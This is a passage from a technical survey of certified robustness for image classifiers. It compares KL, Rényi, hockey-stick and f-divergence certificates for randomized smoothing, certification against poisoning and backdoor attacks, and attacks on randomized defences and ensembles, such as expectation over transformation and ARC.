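These savings come from giving up the guarantee for individual images. In ordinary smoothing, the chance of a false certificate is at most η for every image. Here the 5% is an average, so the rate can be much higher for a rare class, and the 5% average may not hold if future images differ from those used to set the threshold. This weaker guarantee may be acceptable for checking a large collection of images, or for deciding which ones should get the full certificate, but it is a poor fit where a single wrong approval could do serious harm.

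## How good are certificates derived from KL divergence?

For Gaussian noise and two labels, a certificate based on KL divergence gives between 71% and 80% of the exact radius proved by Cohen and colleagues. The exact formula is just as easy to compute, so defenders who use plain Gaussian noise don't need the KL certificate. KL and related divergences are more useful when the noise is too complicated for the exact test, for example when a defender randomises a whole training set.

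### From a divergence to a radius

Any divergence that obeys the data processing inequality gives a certificate in two steps:

1. Find the smallest divergence from P of any distribution with a different top label.
2. Find how far an attack can move the noisy image before the divergence between the two noise clouds reaches that value.

The network cannot increase the divergence, so for any shorter attack Q is too close to P to have a different top label.

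For KL(Q‖P), the first step has a short solution. The cheapest way to change the top label is to bring the runner-up level with the leader, so that q₁ = q₂. The first two terms of the divergence then combine:

$$q_1\ln\frac{q_1}{p_1}+q_2\ln\frac{q_2}{p_2}=2q_1\ln\frac{q_1}{\sqrt{p_1p_2}}$$

The sum is therefore the same as if p₁ and p₂ were both √(p₁p₂). With that replacement, the numbers in P add up to

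$$w=2\sqrt{p_1p_2}+1-p_1-p_2$$

Dividing them by w gives a probability distribution P′, and KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P′) − ln w. The first term is never negative and is zero when Q = P′, so the least divergence is −ln w. Going beyond a tie, or tying with a label that starts out less probable than the runner-up, requires a larger divergence.

The KL divergence between the two noise clouds is ‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Setting this equal to −ln w gives the radius:

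$$R_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\big(2\sqrt{p_1p_2}+1-p_1-p_2\big)}$$

For the cat photograph with P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), w is 0.848 and the nearest tie is (0.44, 0.44, 0.12). KL divergence gives a radius of 0.57σ, compared with 0.64σ from total variation and 0.68σ from the exact formula.

The other direction, KL(P‖Q), gives a smaller radius. Its nearest tie leaves the other labels alone and splits p₁ + p₂ evenly between the top two, so the least divergence is

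$$p_1\ln\frac{2p_1}{p_1+p_2}+p_2\ln\frac{2p_2}{p_1+p_2}$$

Let P and Q be the distributions of votes at the original and perturbed inputs. The smallest KL(P‖Q) that can change the winning class never exceeds ln 2, so the certified radius never exceeds 1.18σ, however one-sided the original vote. This is because KL(P‖Q) averages the log-ratio under P, where the runner-up is rare, so a large rise in the runner-up's share adds little to it. The same rise adds more to KL(Q‖P), which averages under Q, where the runner-up has become common. Gaussian noise distributions centred on the two inputs have the same divergence in both directions, so both certificates are valid and we can use the one with the larger radius.

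### From differential privacy to Rényi divergence

The first certificates for smoothed classifiers came from differential privacy. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as a database and its pixels as the rows. Their method, PixelDP, adds noise so that for any event A and any attack within the budget,

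$$P(A)\le e^{\varepsilon}Q(A)+\tau$$

and the same holds with P and Q swapped. This is the standard definition of differential privacy with parameters ε and τ. (The privacy literature writes δ for τ.) After an attack, the leader's probability is at least (p₁ − τ)/e^ε and any rival's is at most e^ε p₂ + τ. The label is therefore safe if

$$p_1>e^{2\varepsilon}p_2+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\tau$$

The argument also works for averaged softmax scores, and the defender can add the noise at the input or at an inner layer. Lecuyer and colleagues also added the noise in a separate network in front of an unmodified classifier. They certified Inception, a large network for ImageNet, when other certified defences could only handle small networks.

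But PixelDP's radii are small. For Gaussian noise, it relies on a loose formula from the privacy literature that covers only ε up to 1, so even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 0.57σ.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced the privacy condition with Rényi divergence. They proved that changing the top label requires a Rényi divergence D_β(Q‖P) of at least

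$$-\ln\!\Big(1-p_1-p_2+2\Big(\tfrac12\big(p_1^{1-\beta}+p_2^{1-\beta}\big)\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\beta}}\Big)$$

Multiplying this by 2σ²/β and taking the square root gives a radius for each order β, and the certificate uses the largest radius. As β approaches 1, the power mean in the formula becomes the geometric mean √(p₁p₂), which gives the KL result.

*Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) applies the same two steps to KL divergence, Hellinger distance, total variation and chi-squared divergence, which is the sum of (q_c − p_c)²/p_c.

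### The radii compared

The table gives the certified radius for two labels, in units of σ. The last column is for the largest lower bound on p₁ that 100,000 draws can give.

| Method | p₁ = 0.6 | p₁ = 0.9 | p₁ = 0.99 | p₁ = 0.99993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.20 | 0.86 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| Total variation | 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Hellinger | 0.20 | 0.94 | 1.43 | 1.65 |
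| KL(Q‖P) | 0.20 | 1.01 | 1.80 | 2.86 |
| Rényi, best order | 0.20 | 1.03 | 1.91 | 3.22 |
| Exact | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.81 |

The total variation certificate is almost exact when the vote is close, but its radius hardly grows once the vote is clear. KL(Q‖P) gives a larger radius when p₁ is above about 0.92. In practice, most large radii come from images with p₁ well above that, so KL is usually the better of the two when a large radius matters.

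Hellinger distance, KL divergence and chi-squared correspond to orders ½, 1 and 2 of the Rényi family. For two labels, orders 1 and 2 give exactly the same radius, and the best order lies between them, at about 1.4 or 1.5 in the two middle columns. Using the best order increases the KL radius by only 2% at p₁ = 0.9 and 6% at 0.99.

Hayes reports a different ranking, with KL below chi-squared throughout and below Hellinger for every p₁ up to 0.998, because his table mixes two noise variances. His KL entry uses ‖δ‖²/σ² as the divergence between the clouds, which is correct for noise of variance σ²/2, while the other entries assume variance σ². This makes his KL radius too small by a factor of √2. With the same noise throughout, KL always gives a larger radius than Hellinger. If u = (√p₁ − √p₂)², the squared radii are −2 ln(1 − u) for KL and −4 ln(1 − u/2) for Hellinger, and (1 − u/2)² is never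 less than 1 − u.

His formula for total variation has a more serious error. The table gives 2σΦ⁻¹(½ + (p₁ − p₂)/2), but solving his own entries gives (p₁ − p₂)/4 in place of (p₁ − p₂)/2. For two labels, the printed formula gives twice the exact radius, so a program that used it would issue false certificates. Hayes says the total variation curve in his graph is close to the exact one near p₁ = ½, so he probably plotted the correct formula.

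The best divergence also depends on the noise. For Laplace noise of scale b and an attacker with an ℓ1 budget, Li and colleagues let the order of the divergence go to infinity and obtained the radius −b ln(1 − p₁ + p₂). With two labels and p₁ = 0.9, this is 1.61b, compared with 1.21b from KL. They cite a proof that their radius is exact for two labels. The worst possible network makes all its errors where the log-ratio reaches its maximum of ‖δ‖₁/b, and the divergence of order ∞ measures this maximum.

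### Why one divergence is not enough

Suppose that p₁ = 0.99 and the attack has length 1.80σ, the limit of the KL certificate. The two noise clouds then have a KL divergence of 1.61, which is just large enough for the KL bound to allow the vote to change from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.5, 0.5). But no network can produce that change under Gaussian noise, because by the exact formula, the leading label still gets at least 70% of the vote.

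The KL divergence of (0.70, 0.30) from (0.99, 0.01) is only 0.77. The rest of the 1.61 comes from differences between the clouds that are lost however the images are divided into two labels. The KL certificate has to allow for a tie, (0.5, 0.5), because it uses only the total divergence, and other kinds of noise with the same total could produce one.

This loss is too small to explain the whole gap between certificates and attacks. For two labels, the exact radius is at most 1.41 times the KL radius, but Hayes attacked 400 CIFAR-10 images and found adversarial examples at 2 to 2.5 times the KL radius. The attack estimated the gradient by averaging over 1,000 noise draws. Hayes could not tell whether the rest of the gap arose because the networks were more robust than the worst case or because the attack was weak.

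To recover the exact radius, we need a measure that focuses on the event that matters. The hockey-stick divergence of order t is

$$\mathrm{HS}_t(Q\,\|\,P)=\max_A\big[\,Q(A)-t\,P(A)\,\big]$$

The hockey-stick divergence is named after the graph of max(u − t, 0), which is flat up to t and then rises in a straight line. At t = 1 it is total variation. PixelDP's privacy condition is equivalent to the hockey-stick divergence of order e^ε being at most τ.

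Write r for ‖δ‖/σ. The hockey-stick divergence between the two Gaussian clouds is

$$\mathrm{HS}_t=\Phi\Big(\frac r2-\frac{\ln t}{r}\Big)-t\,\Phi\Big(-\frac r2-\frac{\ln t}{r}\Big)$$

Now let A be the event that the answer is not the leading label. With two labels, its probability before the attack is p₂. The definition gives Q(A) ≤ t p₂ + HS_t for every t, so we can choose whichever t is most useful. At t = e^(r²/2), the formula simplifies to HS_t = ½ − tΦ(−r), and therefore

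$$Q(A)\le\tfrac12-t\,\big(\Phi(-r)-p_2\big)$$

This is below ½ whenever p₂ < Φ(−r), which is the same as r < Φ⁻¹(p₁). That is the exact certified radius.

Here t is the ratio of the attacked density to the original density at the centre of the attacked cloud, where the flat boundary of the worst-case classifier lies when the vote is tied. Total variation fixes t at 1, whatever the vote. KL divergence has a different problem, because it is a weighted sum of hockey-stick divergences over all t and we cannot recover the value at the one t we need.

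### Certification as a small optimisation problem

In 2020, Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, put these certificates into one framework. An f-divergence has the form

$$D_h(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_c p_c\,h\!\left(\frac{q_c}{p_c}\right)$$

where h is a convex function with h(1) = 0. Taking h(u) = u ln u gives KL(Q‖P), and h(u) = ½|u − 1| gives total variation. Chi-squared and hockey-stick divergences also belong to the family, as does the square of Hellinger distance. Rényi divergence isn't itself an f-divergence, but a simple conversion turns it into one.

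Suppose that we have limits ε₁, ε₂ and so on for several of these divergences between the noise clouds. We merge all labels other than the top two into one with probability p₃, and solve

$$\min_{q_1,q_2,q_3\ge0}\ q_1-q_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_1+q_2+q_3=1,\quad D_i(Q\,\|\,P)\le\varepsilon_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

If the minimum is positive, no attack within the budget can change the label. The problem has three unknowns, and because it is convex, a computer can solve it reliably and quickly. The only hard part is finding the limits ε_i, which depend only on the noise and the attacker's budget.

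With KL as the only constraint, the solution gives the radius derived above. Adding more divergences never makes the certificate worse, but for two labels it only gives the largest of the separate radii, because each constraint sets its own lower limit on the single number q₁.

Dvijotham and colleagues also proved that hockey-stick divergences give the best certificate that p₁ and p₂ can justify, for any kind of noise. Two well-chosen orders are enough, one to limit the fall in the leader's share and one to limit the rise in the runner-up's. Computing this certificate requires the largest hockey-stick divergence that an attack can cause at each order. The formula above gives this value for Gaussian noise on an image. For more complicated noise, we may know only an upper bound. If so, the certificate is still valid but may be smaller than the best possible one.

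### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker alters training examples to cause errors and may not need to change the image that the network later classifies. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also alters the test image, usually by adding a pattern that the network learned to respond to from the poisoned examples.

Smoothing can defend against both attacks if we treat the training set and the test image as one large input. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train many networks, each on k examples drawn at random with replacement from the n training examples. They add fresh noise to each drawn example, and optionally to its label and to the test image. They then classify the test image by a vote of the networks. The attacker may alter up to j of the n examples, each by a distance of at most α, but may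 not add or remove examples.

The exact test is very hard here because the Neyman–Pearson lemma needs the ratio of two mixtures at every point. Each mixture is a distribution of the noisy training data, with one component for each of the n^k possible draws. f-divergences avoid computing this ratio because they are jointly convex, so the divergence between two mixtures with the same weights is at most the weighted average of the divergences between matching components.

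Suppose that a draw contains s poisoned examples. For Gaussian noise, all that matters is the total length of the change, which is at most α√s. The number s follows a binomial distribution with k trials and probability j/n, so the n^k components reduce to k + 1 groups. For KL divergence, the average has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL}\ \le\ \frac{kj}{n}\cdot\frac{\alpha^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Here kj/n is the average number of poisoned examples in a draw. If the attacker also changes the test image by α′, we add α′²/(2σ²).

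This formula is simple, but the certificate it gives can be weak. In one experiment on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, Rose and Oprea use k = 100 and σ = 0.5. If the attacker changes 1% of the images by a length of 1 each, the KL bound is 2. The table gives the share of the vote that the leading label needs for a certificate, assuming that only two labels get votes.

| Limit on the attack's effect | Share of the vote needed |
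|---|---|
| Random draws only, no noise | No certificate possible |
| KL | 99.5% |
| Total variation | 98.2% |
| Hockey-stick, best order | 96.2% |

KL does worst of the three divergences because a few draws contain several poisoned examples. Total variation levels off at 1 for these draws, while KL keeps growing in proportion to s. Rose and Oprea therefore certify with hockey-stick divergences of all orders. They recommend these whenever possible, and Rényi divergences of all orders otherwise.

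Without noise, total variation alone gives the exact certificate. A draw with no poisoned examples is the same before and after the attack, and the worst case is that every other draw changes the answer. The label is safe if

$$p_1-p_2>2\Big[1-\Big(1-\frac jn\Big)^{k}\Big]$$

The framework reproduces this earlier result by Jia and colleagues. With k = 100, the result cannot certify a label when the attacker controls more than 0.69% of the training set, even if the vote is unanimous. Adding noise makes it possible to certify labels at larger fractions, provided the changes to each example are small.

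Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks for each MNIST ensemble and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 ensemble. On MNIST, noise greatly increased the certified share of poisoned examples when each change had length at most 1. At length 2, the certificate was almost the same as with random draws alone. Noise also lowered accuracy when there was no attack.

Rose and Oprea's method certified far more test images than an earlier defence called RAB. RAB adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set without drawing a subset, so the noise has to mask every poisoned example at once. On a task with only the digits 1 and 7, with changes of length up to 1 to both the poisoned examples and the test image, RAB's certified accuracy was essentially zero once 0.5% of the training set was poisoned. Rose and Oprea's method still certified over 45% of test images when 2% was poisoned. At 2%, there are about 260 poisoned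 examples, but a draw of 100 training examples contains only two of them on average.

Adding noise to the labels was less successful, and beat random draws alone only on tasks with two classes. For the digits 1 and 7, strong noise on both images and labels gave certificates that held with up to 3.5% of the training set poisoned. The label is the only information a network gets about the right answer for a training example, so randomising it does a lot of harm to training.

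The joint convexity bound can also make a certificate understate the classifier's robustness. It is exact only when someone who sees the noisy training data could tell which examples were drawn. Otherwise the bound on the divergence is valid but larger than necessary, and even using hockey-stick divergences cannot correct this.

### Randomness in several steps

A defender might randomise every step of training and then add noise to the test image. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) certifies such combinations with privacy profiles. For each ε, a mechanism's privacy profile gives the smallest τ at which the mechanism satisfies the privacy condition. This τ is the hockey-stick divergence of order e^ε, so the profile contains everything required to compute the exact certificate.

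The same information has another form, called f-differential privacy. It gives the lowest rate of missed detections for each rate of false alarms when someone tries to tell the original input from the attacked one. This is the Neyman–Pearson test in different notation. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses it for defences that look at an image several times, with each step free to depend on the noisy results of earlier ones. If step i uses Gaussian noise σ_i, the certified radius is the same as for one step with noise σ, where

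$$\frac1{\sigma^2}=\sum_i\frac1{\sigma_i^2}$$

Two looks with noise of standard deviation 0.71 therefore give the same radius as one look with 0.5, even if the first look determines where the second is concentrated. KL divergences also add, with each look contributing ‖δ‖²/(2σ_i²). For Gaussian noise, adding up KL divergences therefore doesn't weaken the certificate, provided that we convert the total into an equivalent noise level and use the exact radius formula.

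Other combinations are harder to calculate. Saxena and colleagues point out that f-differential privacy describes them exactly in theory but gives no practical method for calculating the result. Rényi divergences can be added together, but they give looser certificates. Software from the privacy literature can also combine privacy profiles numerically, by approximating the distribution of each step's log-ratio on a grid and then calculating the distribution of the sum.

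They applied this to DP-SGD, a training method that uses random batches, caps each example's influence on the network and adds Gaussian noise at every step. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was higher than with Rényi divergence. To make that comparison, they first had to correct the earlier Rényi analysis, which didn't account for several changed examples affecting the same training step. The method takes considerable computation, since the defender has to train many networks and check R + 1 cases for an attacker who adds or removes R examples.

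A cheaper design splits the training set into N separate parts and trains one network on each. For every answer, the classifier picks a network at random and gives it a noisy copy of the test image. If changing R examples affects at most R networks, and τ₀ is the profile of the noise on the test image, the combined profile for ε ≥ 0 is

$$\tau(\varepsilon)=\frac RN+\Big(1-\frac RN\Big)\tau_0(\varepsilon)$$

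Suppose that N = 100, R = 10, the leading label has 95% of the vote, and the attacker also moves the test image by σ/2. The full profile guarantees that the label keeps at least 78% of the vote, while total variation, which is the profile's value at ε = 0, guarantees only 67%.

### Where KL divergence is still the better tool

Numerical methods now do much of what once required KL or Rényi divergence, but simple formulas are still useful when the calculation would otherwise be long. *CRFL* (2021) uses a closed-form KL certificate for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. It adds noise to the model's parameters, and the certificate bounds the damage that a backdoor attack by some of the devices can do.

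A KL certificate can also beat a hockey-stick certificate when the hockey-stick bound is crude, as it is for Laplace noise against an attacker with an ℓ2 budget. No single attack is worst at every order t, so Rose and Oprea use an upper bound that lets the attacker change about √d of the d numbers (56 for a CIFAR-10 picture) by the full budget each. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a budget of 0.5, their bound would certify a prediction only if the runner-up's share were less than one in a trillion, which no realistic number of votes could establish.

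For the same Laplace noise and budget, the KL divergence is at most 1, as calculated earlier. With two labels, this certifies any picture whose leading label has more than 96.5% of the vote. With uniform noise, any shift moves some of the noisy images to places that the original noise could never reach, so the KL divergence is infinite and gives no certificate. Total variation is finite for small shifts and gives the exact certificate.

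## Does randomness protect against an attacker who expects it?

Randomness by itself gives little protection against an attacker who knows how a defence generates it. The attacker can average over many draws to find a change that works against most of them, or submit the same image repeatedly until one draw gives the wrong answer. The certificates described so far still hold against an attacker who knows the noise distribution, because they limit how far an attack can shift the whole output distribution. Early randomised defences had no such limit. Their designers hoped attackers would struggle to target a network that changed on every run.

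### Averaging over the draws

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), Xie and colleagues scaled each photograph to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a blank 331-pixel frame before classifying it. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each photograph. Their attackers knew the range of sizes and positions, but not which version the network would receive. Attacks that took many small steps usually succeeded against the undefended networks but had almost no effect on the defended ones.

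Dhillon and colleagues (2018) proposed stochastic activation pruning. It randomly sets some of the activations in each layer to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. Liu and colleagues (2018) put noise layers inside the network and averaged its predictions over several runs.

These defences make gradients unreliable. Each run gives the gradient for one random draw, so a step that helps the attacker against that draw may do nothing against the next. Athalye and colleagues solved this problem with expectation over transformation, which attacks the network's average output. If t is the random transformation, then

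$$\nabla\,\mathbb E_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb E_t\big[\nabla f(t(x))\big]$$

The attacker therefore samples t several times, averages the gradients and takes a step. Averaging k samples shrinks the random part of the gradient in proportion to 1/√k and keeps the part common to all the draws. The attacker only needs to know how to sample from the same distribution, not what the next draw will be.

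With k = 10, this attack reduced the accuracy of activation pruning on CIFAR-10 to 9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Dhillon and colleagues had tested their defence only with a single gradient step. For random resizing on ImageNet, Xie and colleagues' strongest attack had left accuracy at 32.8%, and averaging reduced it to 0%. Their attack had used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and they had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. (Liu and colleagues' noise layers were not among the defences that Athalye and colleagues tested.)

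Athalye and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which an attack counted only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. At a perturbation limit of 0.031, accuracy was still below 10% for pruning and was 0% for resizing. A network that is wrong on 90% of draws would be wrong ten times in a row only 35% of the time, so the probability of a wrong answer must have been close to 1 on most of these images.

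The data processing inequality gives no useful guarantee here. Unlike Gaussian noise, resizing and padding don't hide the attacker's change, so anyone who saw the result could nearly always tell whether it came from the original image or the attacker's version. The total variation between the two distributions of resized images is therefore about 1, its maximum. Pruning has the same weakness, because the activations that survive usually still differ.

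Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs that a defence is merely hiding its gradients, such as a single-step attack doing better than a multi-step one, or a black-box attack, which does not use the network's internals, doing better than a white-box attack. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers had started to treat the absence of these signs as proof of real robustness. They argue that the list misses some cases, and that noise-injecting defences often owe most of their apparent robustness to poor gradients.

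### One draw or many

Someone trying to get malware past a scanner needs to succeed only once. If a randomised classifier is wrong on 5% of independent draws, the chance of at least one error in 20 tries is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

and in 100 tries it is over 99%.

The risk bounds of Pinot and colleagues limit the error of a single draw, so they guarantee little against an attacker who can try repeatedly. If an image has the 1% error rate of the earlier example, the Neyman–Pearson bound limits the error rate under attack to 3.4% per draw, which still allows a 50% chance of at least one error in 20 tries. The attacker may not need to change the image, since submitting the original 20 times gives an 18% chance of at least one error.

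A certified vote does survive repeated attempts, because the ideal smoothed classifier isn't random. A deployed system samples the vote, however, so its safety depends on the leading label's margin. In the earlier example with a certified radius of 1.16, an attack of length 0.74 leaves the leading label with 80% of the ideal vote. The chance that this label fails to win a majority of 100 draws is below one in ten million, and 20 tries make no practical difference. An attack of length 1.1 leaves the label with only 55%, and it then gets fewer than half of 100 votes about 13% of the time. If the system doesn't abstain on close votes, the chance of at least one failure in 20 tries is 94%.

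Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10. They ran a base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture and grouped the answers into votes that could not abstain. Even with 100 copies per vote, accuracy fell as the attacker resubmitted the same picture. When they reused the same noise for every vote, the answer never changed, so resubmitting the picture did not help the attacker.

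They state that fixing the noise is at least as good for every picture, but their argument proves this only on average. Suppose the classifier has a 95% chance of labelling a picture correctly on each draw. If the developer fixes one draw in advance, it has a 5% chance of being wrong, in which case the attacker succeeds on the first try. Fresh draws would protect that picture better, because the attacker would have to keep trying. Over many such pictures, however, the fixed draw is right on 95%, while only 36% would withstand 20 fresh draws.

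If the noise is fixed, an attacker who learns it can search for a change that fools the classifier under those particular draws, and the smoothing certificate no longer applies. Lucas and colleagues tested this with projected gradient descent and found that fixed and fresh noise gave about the same accuracy once each vote used five or more noisy copies. They concluded that smoothing resists such attacks because it combines the classifier's answers on many nearby images, not because its noise is unpredictable.

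Lucas and colleagues' results for DiffPure were less clear. This defence adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove both the noise and the attacker's change. Its accuracy under attack was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two patterns, and 88% with fresh noise. They attribute most of the robustness to the denoising. The extra accuracy from varying the noise may not be real robustness, because alternating the noise makes the attacker's successive gradients inconsistent. An attack that averaged over both patterns might have lowered the 83%.

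*Distributional Adversarial Loss* proves that a majority vote over enough fixed draws has an adversarial loss close to that of the original randomised classifier, but the number of draws needed can be very large. Suppose a random draw has at least a 70% chance of giving the correct label on each image within an ℓ∞ budget of 8 colour steps. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 values within that budget, so there are up to 17³⁰⁷² altered pictures. If we add up the chances of failure over all of them, we need about 100,000 draws to be confident that the same fixed set gives the right majority on every one.

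### The game-theoretic argument for mixtures

Besides adding noise, a developer can train several networks and pick one at random for each answer, which is called a randomised ensemble or a mixture. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, made a theoretical case for this by treating attack and defence as a game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses how to move every data point. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own.

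They proved that this game has no equilibrium if neither side randomises. The theorem assumes that there are two classes, that data from both can occur anywhere in the input space, and that the attacker is penalised for moving points. The penalty is either λ for each point moved, with λ between 0 and 1, or proportional to the distance moved.

With this penalty, the attacker moves only the points that are close enough to cross the decision boundary. If the classes are cats and dogs, the points just on the "cat" side after the attack are all dogs, and vice versa. The defender can improve by swapping the labels in this strip, but then the old attack is no longer the best one. Without the penalty, an equilibrium can exist. For example, if the two classes form two bell curves and the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary, the defender can't do better by moving the boundary.

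The second theorem states that a mixture can beat any deterministic classifier h₁ in the penalised game. Let h₂ be the defender's best response to the optimal attack on h₁, which is h₁ with the labels in the strip swapped. The defender uses h₁ with probability w and h₂ otherwise, where

$$\max(\lambda,\,1-\lambda)<w<1$$

Suppose the attacker incurs a penalty of λ for each point moved. Against h₁ alone, the attacker scores 1 − λ for each correctly classified point in the strip. Against the mixture, moving such a point across the boundary works only when the defender draws h₁, so the expected score is w − λ. Leaving it in place has an expected score of 1 − w, because h₂ misclassifies it. Both scores are below 1 − λ. The attacker could also move points from outside the strip into it to fool h₂, but this works with probability 1 − w, which is less than the penalty λ.

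The result therefore depends on the penalty λ. The improvement on each of these points in the strip is less than λ, and when λ = 0 no value of w satisfies the condition. The usual definition of adversarial risk assumes an attacker who can alter every image without penalty, and the theorem does not cover that case. Pinot and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not randomise, but this does not weaken the result, because against a fixed mixture a random choice among attacks does no better than the best of them.

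They then built a mixture for CIFAR-10. They trained one network adversarially, trained a second on adversarial examples against the first, and used the first network 80% of the time. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, the mixture was 55% accurate under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

### Two classifiers and one photograph

Mixing can help without any penalty if the defender has only a few classifiers to choose from. Suppose two linear classifiers both label a photograph "cat" correctly. Their decision boundaries are at right angles, each 0.8 away from the photograph, and the attacker's ℓ2 budget is 1. Moving straight towards either boundary crosses it, so each classifier alone has an adversarial loss of 1. Fooling both requires a move of 0.8 in two perpendicular directions at once, with a total length of

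$$\sqrt{0.8^2+0.8^2}\approx 1.13$$

Fooling both classifiers would take a perturbation larger than the budget, so choosing between them at random lowers the loss to 0.5, as in the earlier coin-toss example. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker could fool both, and choosing at random would not help.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended this reasoning to a whole data distribution. Let R₁ and R₂ be the adversarial risks of two classifiers, and let s be the share of images on which an attacker can fool either one but not both with the same change. Mixing beats the better classifier if and only if s > |R₁ − R₂|. The best mixture is then always 50–50, with risk

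$$\tfrac12\,(R_1+R_2-s)$$

The theorem holds for any two classifiers, any number of labels and any closed and bounded set of allowed changes. For example, with R₁ = 0.55, R₂ = 0.60 and s = 0.20, the mixture has a risk of 0.475. If s were only 0.04, the defender should use the first classifier every time.

This suggests the 2020 mixture was a poor design. Its second network had no robustness, so its adversarial risk was 1. If the first network's risk is 0.54, mixing helps only if s is above 0.46. For that, the attacker would have to be unable to fool both networks at once on about 85% of the images where the first is vulnerable. This is unlikely, since changes that fool one network often fool another. The theorem also rules out a unique best mixture with unequal weights, such as 80–20.

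### Why the mixture looked robust

The 2020 experiments used an attack that followed the gradient of the average loss, as in expectation over transformation. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this attack can fail on a mixture. In the example above, the average gradient points diagonally between the two boundaries. A diagonal move of length 1 goes only 0.71 towards each boundary, so it fools neither classifier. The measured loss is therefore 0, although a move of the same length straight towards one boundary would give 0.5.

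"Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles" proved that for mixtures of two-class linear classifiers, the average-loss attack can miss an adversarial example that exists. The paper's attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time, looking for a change to the input that would also fool the next one. It keeps the change only if the mixture's accuracy does not rise. For two-class linear classifiers that all label the original input correctly, ARC always finds an adversarial example if one exists. It has no such guarantee for neural networks, because there it uses a linear approximation at each step.

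The table shows accuracy under ℓ∞ attack for mixtures built by the 2020 method and a single adversarially trained network. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Data and budget | Single network | Mixture, average-loss attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
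| ImageNet, 4/255 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

In every row, the mixture seemed more robust than the single network under the average-loss attack but was less robust under ARC. Restarting the average-loss attack ten times from random points did not help, because the change with the highest average loss was not the one that fooled the most classifiers. Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested a mixture of three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Its accuracy was 43.4% under the average-loss attack and 14.9% under ARC.

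### When a fixed rule does as well

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that with two labels, for any randomised classifier, some deterministic classifier does at least as well. The theorem uses the ordinary adversarial risk, with no penalty for the attacker. If m(x) is the probability that the randomised classifier answers "cat", each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic rule that answers "cat" whenever m(x) > t.

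For a photograph that does not show a cat, the randomised classifier's loss is the highest value of m that the attacker can reach. If that value is 0.3, the attacker can fool only the rules with thresholds below 0.3, which are 30% of them. The loss therefore equals the average loss of the threshold rules. The same argument works for cats. It gives equality when m is continuous or takes finitely many values, and otherwise the randomised classifier can only be worse. The best threshold rule is at least as good as the average, which proves the theorem.

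The two linear classifiers illustrate this. Their 50–50 mixture gives two useful rules. The "either" rule answers "cat" if at least one classifier does, and the "both" rule answers "cat" only if both do. The attacker cannot fool both classifiers on the cat photograph, so the "either" rule has a loss of 0 there. On a dog photograph in the mirror-image position, the attacker needs to fool only one classifier, so the "either" rule has a loss of 1. The mixture has a loss of 0.5 on both photographs. If 60% of such photographs show cats, the "either" rule has an average loss of 0.4, which is lower than the mixture's. If exactly half do, all three methods have an average loss of 0.5.

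The winning rule may lie outside the defender's original set of classifiers. The "either" rule here, for example, is not linear. In one of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' examples, the best linear classifier has an adversarial risk of 1/3, while a mixture of two linear classifiers has a risk of 1/4. They show that randomised ensembles do not help if the original set already contains the "either" and "both" combinations of its members.

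When the randomness comes from noise added to the input, the threshold rules slightly generalise the smoothed classifier by allowing cut-offs other than one half. The best cut-off doesn't follow from the theorem. The deterministic rule also requires estimating m(x), which takes many runs of the network, whereas drawing a random answer takes one.

### Three or more labels

The theorem fails when there are more than two labels. Take three equally likely photographs of a cat, a dog and a fox, each 1.8 from the other two, and an attacker with a budget of 1. The attacker can reach some shared image from both photographs in any pair, but no image is within reach of all three. A deterministic classifier must give each shared image a single label, so it can protect only one photograph in each pair, and therefore only one of the three, for an adversarial risk of 2/3. A randomised classifier can reduce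 the risk to 1/2 if it picks each of the two possible labels with probability 1/2 wherever an image is within reach of two photographs.

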